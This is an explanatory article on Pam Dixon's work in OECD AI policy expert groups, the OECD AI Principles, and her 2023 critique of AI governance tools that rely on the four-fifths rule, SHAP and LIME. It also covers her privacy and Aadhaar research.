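# Pam Dixon's work in OECD and international AI policy expert groups

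## Dixon's seats at the OECD and what the official records show

Pam Dixon founded the World Privacy Forum in 2003 and is its executive director. The group is a US non-profit that researches privacy and data governance and publishes advice for consumers. According to its *About Us* page, its money comes from consumer-protection foundations, shares of privacy settlements, corporations and individual donors. In 2014, before most governments had an AI policy, Dixon and Robert Gellman published *The Scoring of America*, on companies' secret, automated scoring of consumers. She also studied Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. According to the World Privacy Forum, the Supreme Court of India cited that work twice in its 2018 decision on the system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, gave Dixon its Pioneer Award in 2021.

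Her formal roles in international AI policy are mainly at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries. The OECD writes policy standards that governments agree to follow without any legal duty to do so. One of these is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, which was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has ten parts. Five are values for everyone involved with AI:

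- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy named in particular
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The other five are recommendations to governments:

- invest in AI research and development
- foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing and shared knowledge for AI
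- shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI and works across borders
- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market
- co-operate internationally

An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding, but the OECD expects those who sign up to do their best to carry it out. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed the Principles, including the European Union. The G20 countries drew their own AI principles from the text in June 2019. To help governments apply the Recommendation, the OECD runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website launched in February 2020. The site has a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries and a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which the World Privacy Forum discussed in its 2023 review of such tools.

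### The 2018 expert group

The Principles began with a temporary expert group, which the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form in May 2018. The group was to scope principles that would foster trust in AI and encourage its adoption. The OECD's official list has 55 members. Thirty-three sat for national delegations or the European Commission. Nine came from the four stakeholder groups that represent business, trade unions, the internet's technical community and civil society in OECD digital policy. The remaining thirteen were "invited experts", including Dixon, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind and researchers from Harvard and MIT.

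Civil society had two places of its own in the drafting group, both belonging to the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), the coalition that the OECD has recognised since 2008 as civil society's channel into its digital work. Marc Rotenberg, then head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, held one, and CSISAC's secretary, Suso Baleato, held the other. Dixon was already active in the coalition. The news page of CSISAC (2021) lists her as a member in April 2017, when she joined a panel at a G20 ministerial meeting in Düsseldorf. However, she sat in the drafting group as an expert in her own right, and the official list does not show her representing civil society.

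The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* notice places the third meeting at MIT on 15–17 January 2019, and its *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* notice places the fourth at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 7–9 February. In its list, the OECD confirms the hosts by thanking an MIT research initiative and the AI ministry of the United Arab Emirates for one meeting each. Both notices announce upcoming meetings, so they show that Dixon belonged to the group and was due to attend, but not that she did. They also call her a "delegate" of the expert group, a word the OECD's list does not use for her.

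Her role changed in March 2019, when the group's proposal went to the digital policy committee, where governments decide. According to the World Privacy Forum's notice *OECD Committee on Digital Economic Policy meeting, WPF delegate* (2019), the experts had finished their work and the Forum was now representing civil society while the committee reviewed it. The committee approved a draft at a special meeting in Paris on 14–15 March, and the OECD Council, the organisation's highest decision-making body, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019.

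Two details in Dixon's biographies need correcting against this record. The Forum's About page says the Principles were "ratified" in 2018. The correct year is 2019, as given in the speaker biography that World AI Cannes, a French conference, used in February 2024. Several biographies also say the 2018 group "crafted" the Principles, but according to the OECD's page about the Working Party, the experts developed a proposal that formed the basis for them. Governments then wrote the draft Recommendation in committee, drawing on the experts' output and consulting other OECD bodies.

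### Seats since 2020

The OECD continued the arrangement by launching a Network of Experts in 2020, an informal pool of advisers from government, business, academia and civil society who work in topic groups. The OECD Observatory's *Pam Dixon* page lists her in three of these groups: AI Risk and Accountability, AI Incidents, and AI Futures.

Her presence in the AI Incidents group is the best documented. The OECD formally set up the group in January 2023 to help define and track cases in which AI systems cause harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) distinguished an AI incident, where an AI system has led directly or indirectly to actual harm, from an AI hazard, where it plausibly could. The harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or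 the environment. Perset and Aranda thank Dixon three times, twice as an expert from the World Privacy Forum and once as the representative of CSISAC. In a follow-up, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for reporting such events, seven of them mandatory, and again thank her in both capacities.

The AI Futures group looks at longer-term benefits and risks. It met in July, September and November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Futures* page. According to the Cannes biography, Dixon joined an "AI Foresight Expert Group" in 2023. This is very probably the AI Futures group, since the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit helps to run it.

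The OECD created the Working Party on AI Governance in 2022 as an official organ and gave it the same abbreviation, AIGO, that the 2018 experts had used. It directs the OECD's work on AI policy. Governments nominate its delegates, most of whom are national officials. Civil society takes part through CSISAC, where Dixon has her most substantial role. CSISAC's members elected her organisation to the coalition's steering committee in December 2021. The committee has six to eight members, who serve two-year terms. CSISAC gives them access to the draft documents that government delegates see, on condition that they respect the OECD's disclosure rules.

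Biographies describe her role there in several ways. OECD's *Pam Dixon* page for a 2022 conference describes her as leading CSISAC's work on AI, while OECD's *Pam Dixon* page for a 2023 event describes her as co-chairing its work with the Working Party. The Federalist Society's undated *Pam Dixon* page lists her as sole chair. The Forum's own account, which is the most specific and probably the safest, is that it co-leads the work with ADC, a civil rights group in Argentina. In all of these accounts, she helps run civil society's participation. She does not co-chair the Working Party itself, though a quick reading of "co-chairs the civil society multistakeholder work in OECD's AI Working Party" might suggest that she does.

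The Working Party is under the Digital Policy Committee, which approved the draft Principles under its previous name and took its current name in 2024. Dixon was due to attend the committee's meeting in Paris on 18–22 November 2024 as a civil society delegate, according to the World Privacy Forum notice *Executive Director Pam Dixon to attend OECD Digital Policy Committee as delegate* (2024).

### What an expert seat allows

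Under the July 2024 terms of reference for the OECD's Network of Experts, governments and the stakeholder groups nominate people, and the co-chairs of each topic group decide whether to invite them. The co-chairs and the OECD's staff, the Secretariat, can also invite people directly for specialised knowledge or to balance a group. Participants are either members or observers. Dixon's profile lists her as both, but the difference hardly matters because the two have the same role, except that members may get priority when a meeting room is short of space.

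A term lasts one year, after which the co-chairs decide whether to renew it based on interest, attendance and the expertise the group needs next. The OECD does not pay participants and covers their travel only in exceptional cases. It asks them to exercise judgment regardless of their nominators' interests, so an expert nominated by CSISAC is not supposed to act purely as its advocate.

The groups only advise. They are not official OECD bodies and take no official decisions, and the Secretariat drafts their reports. Co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning nobody objects to a text in the last meetings or through official channels. They can settle for rough consensus, where a minority disagrees but at least half the participants plus one agree. If a group reaches neither, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally. A name in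 the acknowledgements therefore shows that a person contributed, but not that she agreed with the result, let alone wrote any of it.

Participants can't easily fill the gap themselves either. They may not release material from the groups without its source's permission, and they may not use the discussions for other purposes. The Secretariat records meetings but may publish only a recap that leaves out who said what, unless a participant agrees to be quoted. The AI Futures group followed a similar practice before these terms existed. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) notes that the September 2023 sessions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

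In the incidents paper, Perset and Aranda specify that harm to "groups of people" includes harm to communities, whether their members share a place or some other characteristic. Dixon gave feedback on the paper, and the World Privacy Forum's mission statement commits it to protecting the rights of "individuals and groups of people". The paper does not show whether she influenced the clarification about groups, because it lists 43 people associated with the expert group who contributed orally or in writing but does not match any of them to a passage.

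The 2024 terms did not govern the 2018 group, but so many people contributed to the Principles that tracing a clause to any one of them is even harder. Besides the 55 members, the OECD thanks 17 other people for their input, eight of them for work in the subgroups. The Principles then went through the committee's own drafting, consultation with other parts of the OECD, and the Council. The OECD's published history of the Recommendation credits the experts collectively and does not attribute wording to anyone.

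The Recommendation would very likely have mentioned privacy without Dixon, although privacy is the obvious place to look for her influence. The word appears in the second principle, among the risks listed under accountability, and in the recommendation on open datasets. The group included Rotenberg, whose organisation also specialised in privacy, and a privacy and public policy manager from the business delegation. The Recommendation was meant to complement privacy standards that the OECD had adopted long before 2018. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the text on privacy would have taken the same form without her.

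### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD has also revised the Principles twice since the 2018 experts prepared their text. In November 2023 the Council changed the definition of an "AI system", mainly to keep up with generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Under the new definition, a system's objectives may be implicit as well as explicit. The OECD also meant it to emphasise that input can come from people or machines. The definition adds "content" to the list of outputs, replaces "real" environments with "physical" ones, and allows for systems that keep changing after deployment.

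The second revision, on 3 May 2024, added language on misinformation and disinformation, on misuse, and on uses outside a system's intended purpose. It also called for ways to override, repair or safely retire systems that risk causing undue harm. Governments clarified what information AI actors should disclose, put more weight on responsible business conduct and on compatible rules across borders, and added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. They also moved the passages on traceability and risk management under accountability.

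The Working Party prepared the five-year review of the Principles, and the changes proposed for this second revision followed from the review's conclusions. Dixon was co-leading civil society's participation in the Working Party by 2023, so any part the World Privacy Forum had in the update most likely came through that participation. The public record does not confirm this, since the OECD's history of the revisions names no individual contributors and the Forum's About page mentions neither revision.

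### Which roles are current in 2026

Dixon's OECD.AI profile was still online in March 2026 and listed all three expert groups. This does not prove she still holds the seats, because they expire every year unless the co-chairs renew them, and the structure around them has changed. In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), until then a separate initiative of governments. The OECD has since announced that its Network of Experts and GPAI's experts are forming a single new community. The merged partnership has 46 member countries plus the European Union, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page puts the expert community at more than 500 people. Civil society organisations attend the Plenary, the partnership's main working body, as observers who can speak but have no part in decisions.

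The latest dated OECD document that names Dixon in a role appears to be the March 2025 paper on incident reporting, which covers work done in 2024. She certainly leads the World Privacy Forum. Her three expert seats and her civil society role in the Working Party were listed in 2026, but no dated record confirms that she still holds them.

The profile is also poor independent confirmation of anything in the biography on the Forum's About page. Much of it matches that biography almost word for word, and the About page still lists a report as "forthcoming in 2023". The OECD also attaches a disclaimer that the views on the profile page are not necessarily its own.

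This also affects her roles outside the OECD. Both biographies list her as co-chair of a data governance working group under the UN Statistical Commission and, with the US Centers for Disease Control, of a research network at the World Health Organization (WHO). The Forum says it leads the UN group jointly with Poland's statistics office. *Pam Dixon*, a speaker biography used for events in 2024 and May 2025, keeps the UN post but lists her WHO role as expert advisor to its Health Data Collaborative, so the WHO co-chairmanship may well have ended.

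## The 2023 review of AI governance tools and the OECD's reply

The OECD's group documents do not show which ideas were Dixon's, but in December 2023 she co-wrote a critique that covered some of the OECD's work. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) examined the guides, questionnaires and software that governments and international bodies publish to help people put AI principles into practice. Her co-author, Kate Kaye, is a former journalist and the World Privacy Forum's deputy director. Both belonged to the OECD's Network of Experts at the time.

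Their main result was that seven of the 18 tools referred to at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised. One is the four-fifths rule, a US test for discrimination in hiring. The other two, SHAP and LIME, are methods for explaining why an AI system produced a particular output. This count of references is sound, but it does not show that the seven tools failed.

### How the review worked

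Kaye and Dixon define an AI governance tool as a socio-technical tool for putting trustworthy AI into practice by mapping, measuring or managing AI systems and their risks. "Socio-technical" means the tool deals with people and institutions as well as software. The definition excludes laws and regulations but is broad enough to include a checklist for civil servants, a scoring system or a package of code.

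Kaye said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that the research began in late April 2023. It ended on 31 October. She and Dixon surveyed more than 30 tools and related projects from 13 national jurisdictions, leaving out companies' own products. They also read research from 2017 to 2023 on AI fairness and explainability, and consulted 14 experts, most of them academics.

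Eighteen of the tools fully met the definition. Four came from the United States and three from Singapore, and two were collections run by the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank. Kaye and Dixon then checked each one for the three measures. They also counted any tool that recommended Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 or BlackBoxAuditing, three software packages that use the four-fifths threshold. Appendix C of the review lists the seven matches:

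| Tool | Measures found | How they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard bidding terms for AI projects | LIME | The procurement agency suggests it as a possible explanation method |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | The bank covers them in a detailed workbook section |
| India's responsible AI paper | SHAP, LIME | The think tank NITI Aayog mentions both |
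| Monetary Authority of Singapore's Veritas method | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | The authority refers to all five, but warns that explanation methods can introduce bias |
| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | The software runs SHAP through a plug-in |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | AI Fairness 360 | The office gives it as an example of guidance |
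| OECD catalogue | 15 entries | The OECD lists tools that mostly come from others |

Seven out of 18 is 38.9%, which Kaye and Dixon report as "more than 38%". Six of the seven tools involve SHAP, LIME or Shapley values and four involve the four-fifths rule, with three tools in both groups. In the main text of the review, Kaye and Dixon mistakenly put the number of national government tools that mention SHAP or LIME at six. The appendix has only four, and the total is six only if it includes the OECD and the development bank.

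### The four-fifths rule

The rule comes from US guidelines on employee selection issued in 1978. For each race, sex or ethnic group, an employer works out the share of applicants it selected, then divides that share by the highest group's share. If it selected 50% of one group and 30% of another, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. That is below 0.8, so US enforcement agencies would generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact" on the second group.

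It is only evidence, though. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can amount to adverse impact and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start of a case. Group size is one reason for caution. With ten applicants in each group, five hires against three gives a ratio of 0.6, but the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each, selection rates of 50% and 42% pass the test at 0.84, although chance would almost never produce such a gap.

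This judgment disappears when a programmer turns the rule into code. Software can calculate the ratio for any yes-or-no decision, including a loan. If a bank approves 90% of applicants from one group and 75% from another, the ratio is 0.83, which passes. But the bank refuses 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, so people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be turned down. The 1978 guidelines deal only with employment, so they don't help a lender choose between these comparisons.

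Some software is also designed to remove the disparity. IBM developed AI Fairness 360, which includes an algorithm called the Disparate Impact Remover that changes the data before it is used to train a model. Kaye and Dixon cite research that found the technique's performance unstable.

Outside the United States, the 80% threshold usually has no legal standing, and the groups that need protection may be different. An Indian lender, for example, would have to consider caste, which the US guidelines do not name. In any country, the ratios can also miss discrimination against combinations of groups. If equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply for loans, and a bank approves every Black man and every white woman but nobody else, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex. Both ratios are then 1, yet no Black woman gets a loan. Researchers call this "fairness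 gerrymandering".

### How SHAP and LIME explain an output

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, became popular after a 2017 paper. It adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1951 idea for dividing a game's winnings among players according to what each contributed. In SHAP, the players are a model's inputs, called features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

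For example, a model might predict an average default risk of 20% and a risk of 50% for one loan applicant. SHAP has to divide the extra 30 points between two features, the applicant's low income and missed payments. Income alone would raise the prediction to 25%, and missed payments alone would raise it to 40%. If SHAP adds income first, income accounts for 5 points and missed payments for 25. If it adds missed payments first, they account for 20 points and income for 10. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 7.5 points to income and 22.5 to missed payments. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the software often has to estimate the average.

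SHAP attributes 22.5 points of this applicant's risk to the missed payments, but without them the risk would fall by 25 points, from 50% to 25%. The figures differ because the two features interact and SHAP splits the interaction between them. Because SHAP values add up neatly, it is easy to mistake them for the effect of removing a feature. The results also depend on which features the modeller treats as players and which as redundant. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

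LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from 2016 and takes a different route:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, for instance the same applicant with a higher income or fewer missed payments.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the predictions.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions.
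5. It reads off which features count most in the simple model, and presents them as the explanation.

The explanation therefore describes a simple approximation of the model near one case. If predicted risk falls as income rises to a certain level and then climbs again, LIME will show that more income lowers predicted risk for a poor applicant and raises it for a rich one. Both explanations can be right for those applicants, but neither describes the model as a whole.

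Combining many single explanations doesn't reliably solve this. If income adds 10 points to one person's risk and takes 10 off another's, the average effect is zero, while the average size of the effect is 10. An auditor could report that income is irrelevant or very important, depending on which average they use. Verma and Dickerson (2021), in *Pitfalls of Explainable ML*, also concluded from their experience in industry that global explanations built from local ones depend heavily on the aggregation method and so are not reliable.

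LIME also picks its altered copies at random. Kaye and Dixon, relying on an interview with the computer scientist Tim Miller, write that a second run on the same case will give a different explanation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* page warns that explanations "can be unstable", which is more careful and probably more accurate.

Kaye and Dixon also cite a 2020 attack on both methods by Dylan Slack and colleagues. The altered inputs often look unlike real cases, so a developer can deliberately build a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives harmless answers to the artificial ones. The explanation will then hide the discrimination.

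### What the 38% figure counts

Kaye and Dixon describe the three measures as "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context". "Off-label" is a medical term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose, and it suits the four-fifths rule well. It suits SHAP and LIME less well, because they were designed to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. The complaint against them is mostly that they do this unreliably, or that people read too much into the results. Only four of the 18 tools involve the four-fifths rule, and only one names it directly.

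The count also gives equal weight to very different references. AI Verify runs SHAP, while the US Government Accountability Office only points to AI Fairness 360, which contains more than 70 fairness metrics and ten algorithms for reducing bias, according to the OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360* entry. An agency could use AI Fairness 360 without applying the four-fifths rule. The count includes the Monetary Authority of Singapore even though it warned readers about explanation methods. In *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Kaye told Andrews that the researchers did not know enough about the authority's tool to judge how much the four-fifths rule affected it.

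The sample is another weakness. Kaye and Dixon chose the 18 tools because they fitted a definition, but they settled its wording on 10 November 2023, after the research had closed. With so few tools, reclassifying one changes the result by more than five percentage points. The figure is not an estimate for governance tools worldwide, and Kaye and Dixon note that they did not study "the universe of all tools". They also did not test the seven tools on AI systems or trace any harm to a person.

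Publicity for the review was less careful. Kaye told Hendrix that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes", and Andrews reported that more than a third had "critical flaws". The appendix does not support either description for all seven of those tools.

Independent evidence supports the criticism of the measures much better than it supports the percentage. Verma and Dickerson and the Alan Turing Institute describe the same weaknesses in SHAP or LIME, but they did not examine government tools. Researchers have also developed many variants of LIME to make it more stable and faithful, so a reference to the method is weaker evidence of a problem now than it was in 2023. The more useful question is what happens when organisations apply such tools, and Kaye discusses research on this in the Forum's follow-up podcast episode, *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*.

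### The OECD catalogue and Perset's reply

The OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI was the most awkward of the seven matches for Dixon because, according to Andrews, she had helped create it. This is plausible, since the catalogue's web page lists the civil society coalition CSISAC as a partner. The page thanks several people from Duke University individually but does not name Dixon. Her biography in the review lists her OECD expert groups but not any work on the catalogue. Since the review calls for disclosure of conflicts of interest, it would have been better to mention the connection there.

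The number of affected entries is "at least 12" in the review's findings but 15 in its appendix and in Andrews. The higher figure includes Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing as well as the 12 listed entries that involve SHAP, LIME or other methods derived from Shapley values.

The count of fifteen is still arguably too high. It includes SHAP and LIME twice each, apparently because the catalogue lists software and mathematical metrics separately. It also includes Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, which measure how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's performance. Most of the criticism of SHAP does not apply to these two because they do not explain predictions.

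Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, replied through Andrews that the OECD knew of the concerns and agreed with them, but could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool. It would also take feedback on specific tools and on options for "red-teaming" applications such as LIME and SHAP, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Dixon told VentureBeat that the OECD had shown it was willing to work with the Forum, and that six months of concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements.

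Nearly three years later, there is little sign of them in the entries that Kaye and Dixon criticised. At least nine of the 15 were still in the catalogue in late 2025 or 2026. The OECD still describes AI Fairness 360 as designed for practical use in fields "as wide-ranging as finance, human capital management, healthcare, and education", and does not warn about the four-fifths rule. Its Aequitas entry has no such warning either.

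The OECD's entry for SHAP has arguably got worse. An older version described SHAP as giving each feature an importance value "for a particular prediction". By February 2026 the OECD had replaced this with a "theoretically sound approach for interpreting complex models", which removed the clearest indication that SHAP explains one output at a time. The new text also lists "feature independence" among the method's proven properties. The 2017 paper did not prove this property, and independence is an assumption behind some ways of estimating SHAP values.

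The same entry has a plainer mistake. It lists 18,717 citations, 11,500 GitHub stars and 1,800 copies of the code, the same three numbers the OECD gives for LIME. The OECD's separate *SHAP* page, which covers the software, lists 18,389 stars. Somebody very probably copied LIME's figures into this entry.

The OECD's LIME entry explains the method clearly and presents it as a powerful aid to trust in healthcare, finance and legal decisions, but gives no limitations. The Alan Turing Institute lists four on a short page, including instability and poor performance on highly non-linear models. The OECD could also list limitations without testing the tools itself.

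The OECD is also inconsistent about how much checking it does. It says on its methodology page that the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in the disclaimer at the foot of the same page it says that the tools "are not vetted". It adds in its disclosures that it does not independently verify third-party submissions. The most charitable reading is that staff check the descriptions but not the tools, and the errors in the SHAP entry suggest that they check even the descriptions only lightly.

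The OECD now selects tools partly by popularity. It automatically collects AI projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site, if they rank in roughly the top tenth for stars and copies. ChatGPT does some of the classification, which is later reviewed for quality. Popularity is a poor filter for the problem that Kaye and Dixon found, because SHAP and LIME are among the most popular methods.

The catalogue has improved in some ways. The OECD reviews it twice a year and has a rule for removing initiatives that go two years without an update. Several entries added in October and November 2026 include caveats, such as a note that a Korean record-keeping product "does not certify compliance". The promised system for reporting problems is harder to find. The submission page lists a general contact, and entries have a "Modify this tool" link, but neither explains how to report a faulty tool.

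### What Kaye and Dixon proposed

The simplest proposal was better labelling. Kaye and Dixon want each tool to come with its developer's name, release date, test results, data policy and likely cost, along with a way to complain. The label should also state where the tool is and isn't suitable, and who funded it. The funding statement matters because some companies make both the AI systems that need checking and the tools for checking them.

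For testing, they turned to the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle in ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. To apply it to LIME, a developer would first define the tool's purpose and setting, choose test data and set the minimum acceptable performance. The developer would then run the experiments, including attempts to fool the tool. Next, the developer would check, ideally with outside reviewers, whether the tests covered enough data and settings. Finally, the developer would publish the results in language that ordinary users can follow, fix the tool and start again.

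A tool can pass all of this and still measure the wrong thing. Kaye and Dixon therefore also recommend measurement modelling, which compares what a metric captures with what a policy is meant to achieve. A government that wants lenders to treat people fairly would ask what "fairly" means in lending and whether a ratio of approval rates reflects it. A pass mark alone cannot settle that, as the example of the bank that approved 90% and 75% of applicants shows. Kaye and Dixon also cite an audit of two systems that predict job applicants' personalities, which found their scores too unstable for the systems to count as valid tests.

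They wanted the OECD to lead on standards for organisations that publish catalogues. Their draft adapts a framework the OECD published in 2021, which they reproduce in Appendix D. The adapted version has ten categories and covers a tool's context of use, validity and reliability, data policy and any conflicts of interest. They also wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build the evidence base by bringing people together to test tools and agree on how to evaluate them.

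These are sensible proposals, but Kaye and Dixon had little evidence that they would work for AI. They acknowledged that nobody had systematically applied this kind of quality assessment to governance tools, and they did not run a trial themselves. Assessing tools could also require considerable resources in a catalogue that anyone can submit to, as Perset said of vetting. Labelling is the easiest place to start, since published research already documents the limitations of SHAP and LIME. The World Privacy Forum has kept pressing for the larger project, and in its comments on the US AI Action Plan it again asked for a repeatable way to test governance tools.

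## Her public statements on privacy, identity and AI

Dixon's signed statement on the OECD AI Principles dates from 15 March 2019, the day the OECD's digital policy committee approved the draft. Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, called the text "strong" and welcomed its protections for human rights and privacy, but wrote that "only time will reveal" whether it would match the reach and impact of the OECD's privacy guidelines. Price (2019), in *Forty-Two Countries Adopt New OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted the OECD's announcement that its 36 member countries and six others had signed up to the principles when they were formally adopted in May.

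She wrote this general praise as a participant on the day of the approval and did not discuss any particular clause on privacy. Other specialists were more critical. The OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) reports that experts in a 2021 review of the privacy guidelines found that most AI principles mention privacy in general terms, without connecting it to what AI systems can do.

### The privacy guidelines as a yardstick

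The privacy guidelines were a high standard for comparison. They restate the Fair Information Practices, a code that a US government advisory committee published in 1973. The first of its five principles, according to Northeastern University's *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, bans systems of personal records whose existence is secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *The Code of Fair Information Practices* lists the other four. People must be able to find out what their records contain, correct them, and stop others from reusing them for a new purpose without consent. Organisations must make sure the data are reliable and guard against misuse.

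The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) turned these ideas into eight principles:

- Collection limitation: organisations collect data lawfully, fairly and within limits.
- Data quality: the data are relevant, accurate and up to date.
- Purpose specification: organisations state their purpose by the time they collect the data.
- Use limitation: any incompatible use needs the person's consent or legal authority.
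- Security safeguards: organisations protect data against loss, misuse and unauthorised access.
- Openness: people can find out what data exist, what they are for and who controls them.
- Individual participation: people can see data about themselves and challenge them.
- Accountability: whoever controls the data answers for following the other principles.

Under these principles, a clinic that collects phone numbers for appointment reminders could not sell them to an advertiser unless its patients agreed or a law allowed it. The principles protect "personal data", which the OECD defines as information about an identified or identifiable individual. That definition matters for Dixon's later work on groups.

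The guidelines are not binding, but governments have largely put them into law. Every country that answered the questionnaire for the OECD's 2021 review had privacy legislation and an authority to enforce it. In *Fair Information Practices*, Gellman (2025) also credits the practices underlying the guidelines with shaping many national privacy laws.

The AI Principles have spread quickly by comparison. By 2024 the OECD could cite their influence on the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe and the US standards institute NIST. Their impact is harder to compare, because privacy regulators have had decades to enforce their laws and most AI laws are still new.

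### "Do no harm" and India's Aadhaar system

Dixon's other long-running theme is that identity systems must "do no harm". She set it out in her research on Aadhaar, the Indian system that gives residents a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and personal details in a central database. Her fieldwork began in 2010, when India started enrolling people without a law to govern the system. In *A Failure to "Do No Harm"* (2017), Dixon argued that governments should put data protection in place before they deploy such technology.

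By the time she published, Aadhaar had more than a billion enrollees. It had started as a voluntary way to help people claim subsidies, but was now required for filing taxes and getting school scholarships. Citing government figures, Dixon reported that the system failed to match 49% of holders in the state of Jharkhand to their biometric records. People whose fingerprints or irises did not match could lose food or fuel benefits. She also objected that women leaving prostitution had to give up their anonymity by enrolling before they could receive rehabilitation services.

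Dixon used "do no harm" to mean that neither the government issuing an identity nor anyone else connected to the system should use it in ways that could hurt the people who hold it. She considered legislation "a must" for digital identity and did not accept voluntary principles as a substitute.

India's Supreme Court kept Aadhaar in 2018 but restricted its use. In *Identity ecosystems are a central aspect of global digitalization*, an essay for International Identity Day, Dixon (2022) called the result "significantly improved". One improvement she described lets people give a bank a temporary 16-digit number instead of their permanent one. She still wanted international rules, and hoped the OECD would develop principles for digital identity similar to its privacy guidelines.

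According to the background notes to a later statement, *World Privacy Forum Commemorates International ID Day 2024* (Dixon, 2024), the court's dissent accepted her arguments about "do no harm" and "privacy by obscurity" (the protection people once had because paper records were hard to search). A dissent does not decide a case, so this does not show that her arguments produced the reforms.

### The 2023 argument for evidence

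Dixon returned to the timing of rules in the 2023 review of AI governance tools, which she wrote with Kaye. They begin by separating data governance from privacy. Data governance covers everything an organisation does with data, from collection and documentation to quality, security and sharing. Privacy is the part of data governance that protects the personal data of individuals or groups. A hospital that records where its training data came from is practising data governance, even if the data identify nobody.

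They write that the Fair Information Practices were sound but too general, so governments had to work out the details as they went along. The 1973 code did not call for privacy agencies, for example, but countries found them useful and copied one another. The European Union adopted a data protection directive in the 1990s, ran into problems with it, and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities have enforced since 2018. Privacy impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a project's privacy risks, took about a decade to mature.

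Some of these solutions also worked poorly in other places. Kaye and Dixon argue that the GDPR and the laws modelled on it, which rest on individual rights, can be a poor fit where communities hold rights over data together, as in Māori approaches to privacy. For example, one person can consent to sharing their own DNA, but the results may also reveal something about relatives and the wider community, who were never asked. The United Nations (2025) has since described Indigenous data as including any information that "may affect" Indigenous peoples, with genetic data as one example.

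Kaye and Dixon conclude from this history that nobody yet knows which structures will protect privacy under advanced AI. They want governments to gather evidence and test both technical systems and policies before settling on new rules. They warn that otherwise regulation may not fit the problem.

But people have to live with AI systems while evidence about them is still being gathered, and Dixon's own research shows that delaying regulation can cause problems. India let Aadhaar expand for years without a privacy law, and she found that legislating afterwards was "extremely difficult". The 2023 review describes how some countries regulated credit scores from the 1970s, but almost nobody regulated the thousands of other scores that companies assign to people, and their use became widespread and opaque.

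Kaye and Dixon's partial answer is that governments already have protections they can use. They want AI policy to build on existing human rights and privacy law, and point out that credit-scoring rules have long given people ways to correct errors, dispute decisions and obtain redress. They also say nobody should deploy an AI system without evaluating and reducing its risks at the same time. They accept that AI policy cannot take decades and call quick responses "on the whole hopeful".

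This is a more reasonable position than "evidence before rules" suggests, and it is mostly compatible with what Dixon wrote about India, where lawmakers already had tested privacy principles and draft bills based on them. The difficult case is when a system already in use causes a new kind of harm that existing law does not cover. Dixon's 2017 argument would support legislating early, while the 2023 argument would support finding out more first. Kaye and Dixon do not say how much evidence would be enough, and some of it may not exist until people have been harmed.

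### Where the OECD agrees

The OECD published its own study of AI and privacy in the summer of 2024. It named several contributors, including the three co-chairs of an expert group on AI, data and privacy, and Rotenberg, who served with Dixon in the 2018 expert group, but it did not name Dixon. She helped lead civil society's participation in one of the two working parties behind the study, so she may have seen drafts, but there is no basis for crediting her with any of it.

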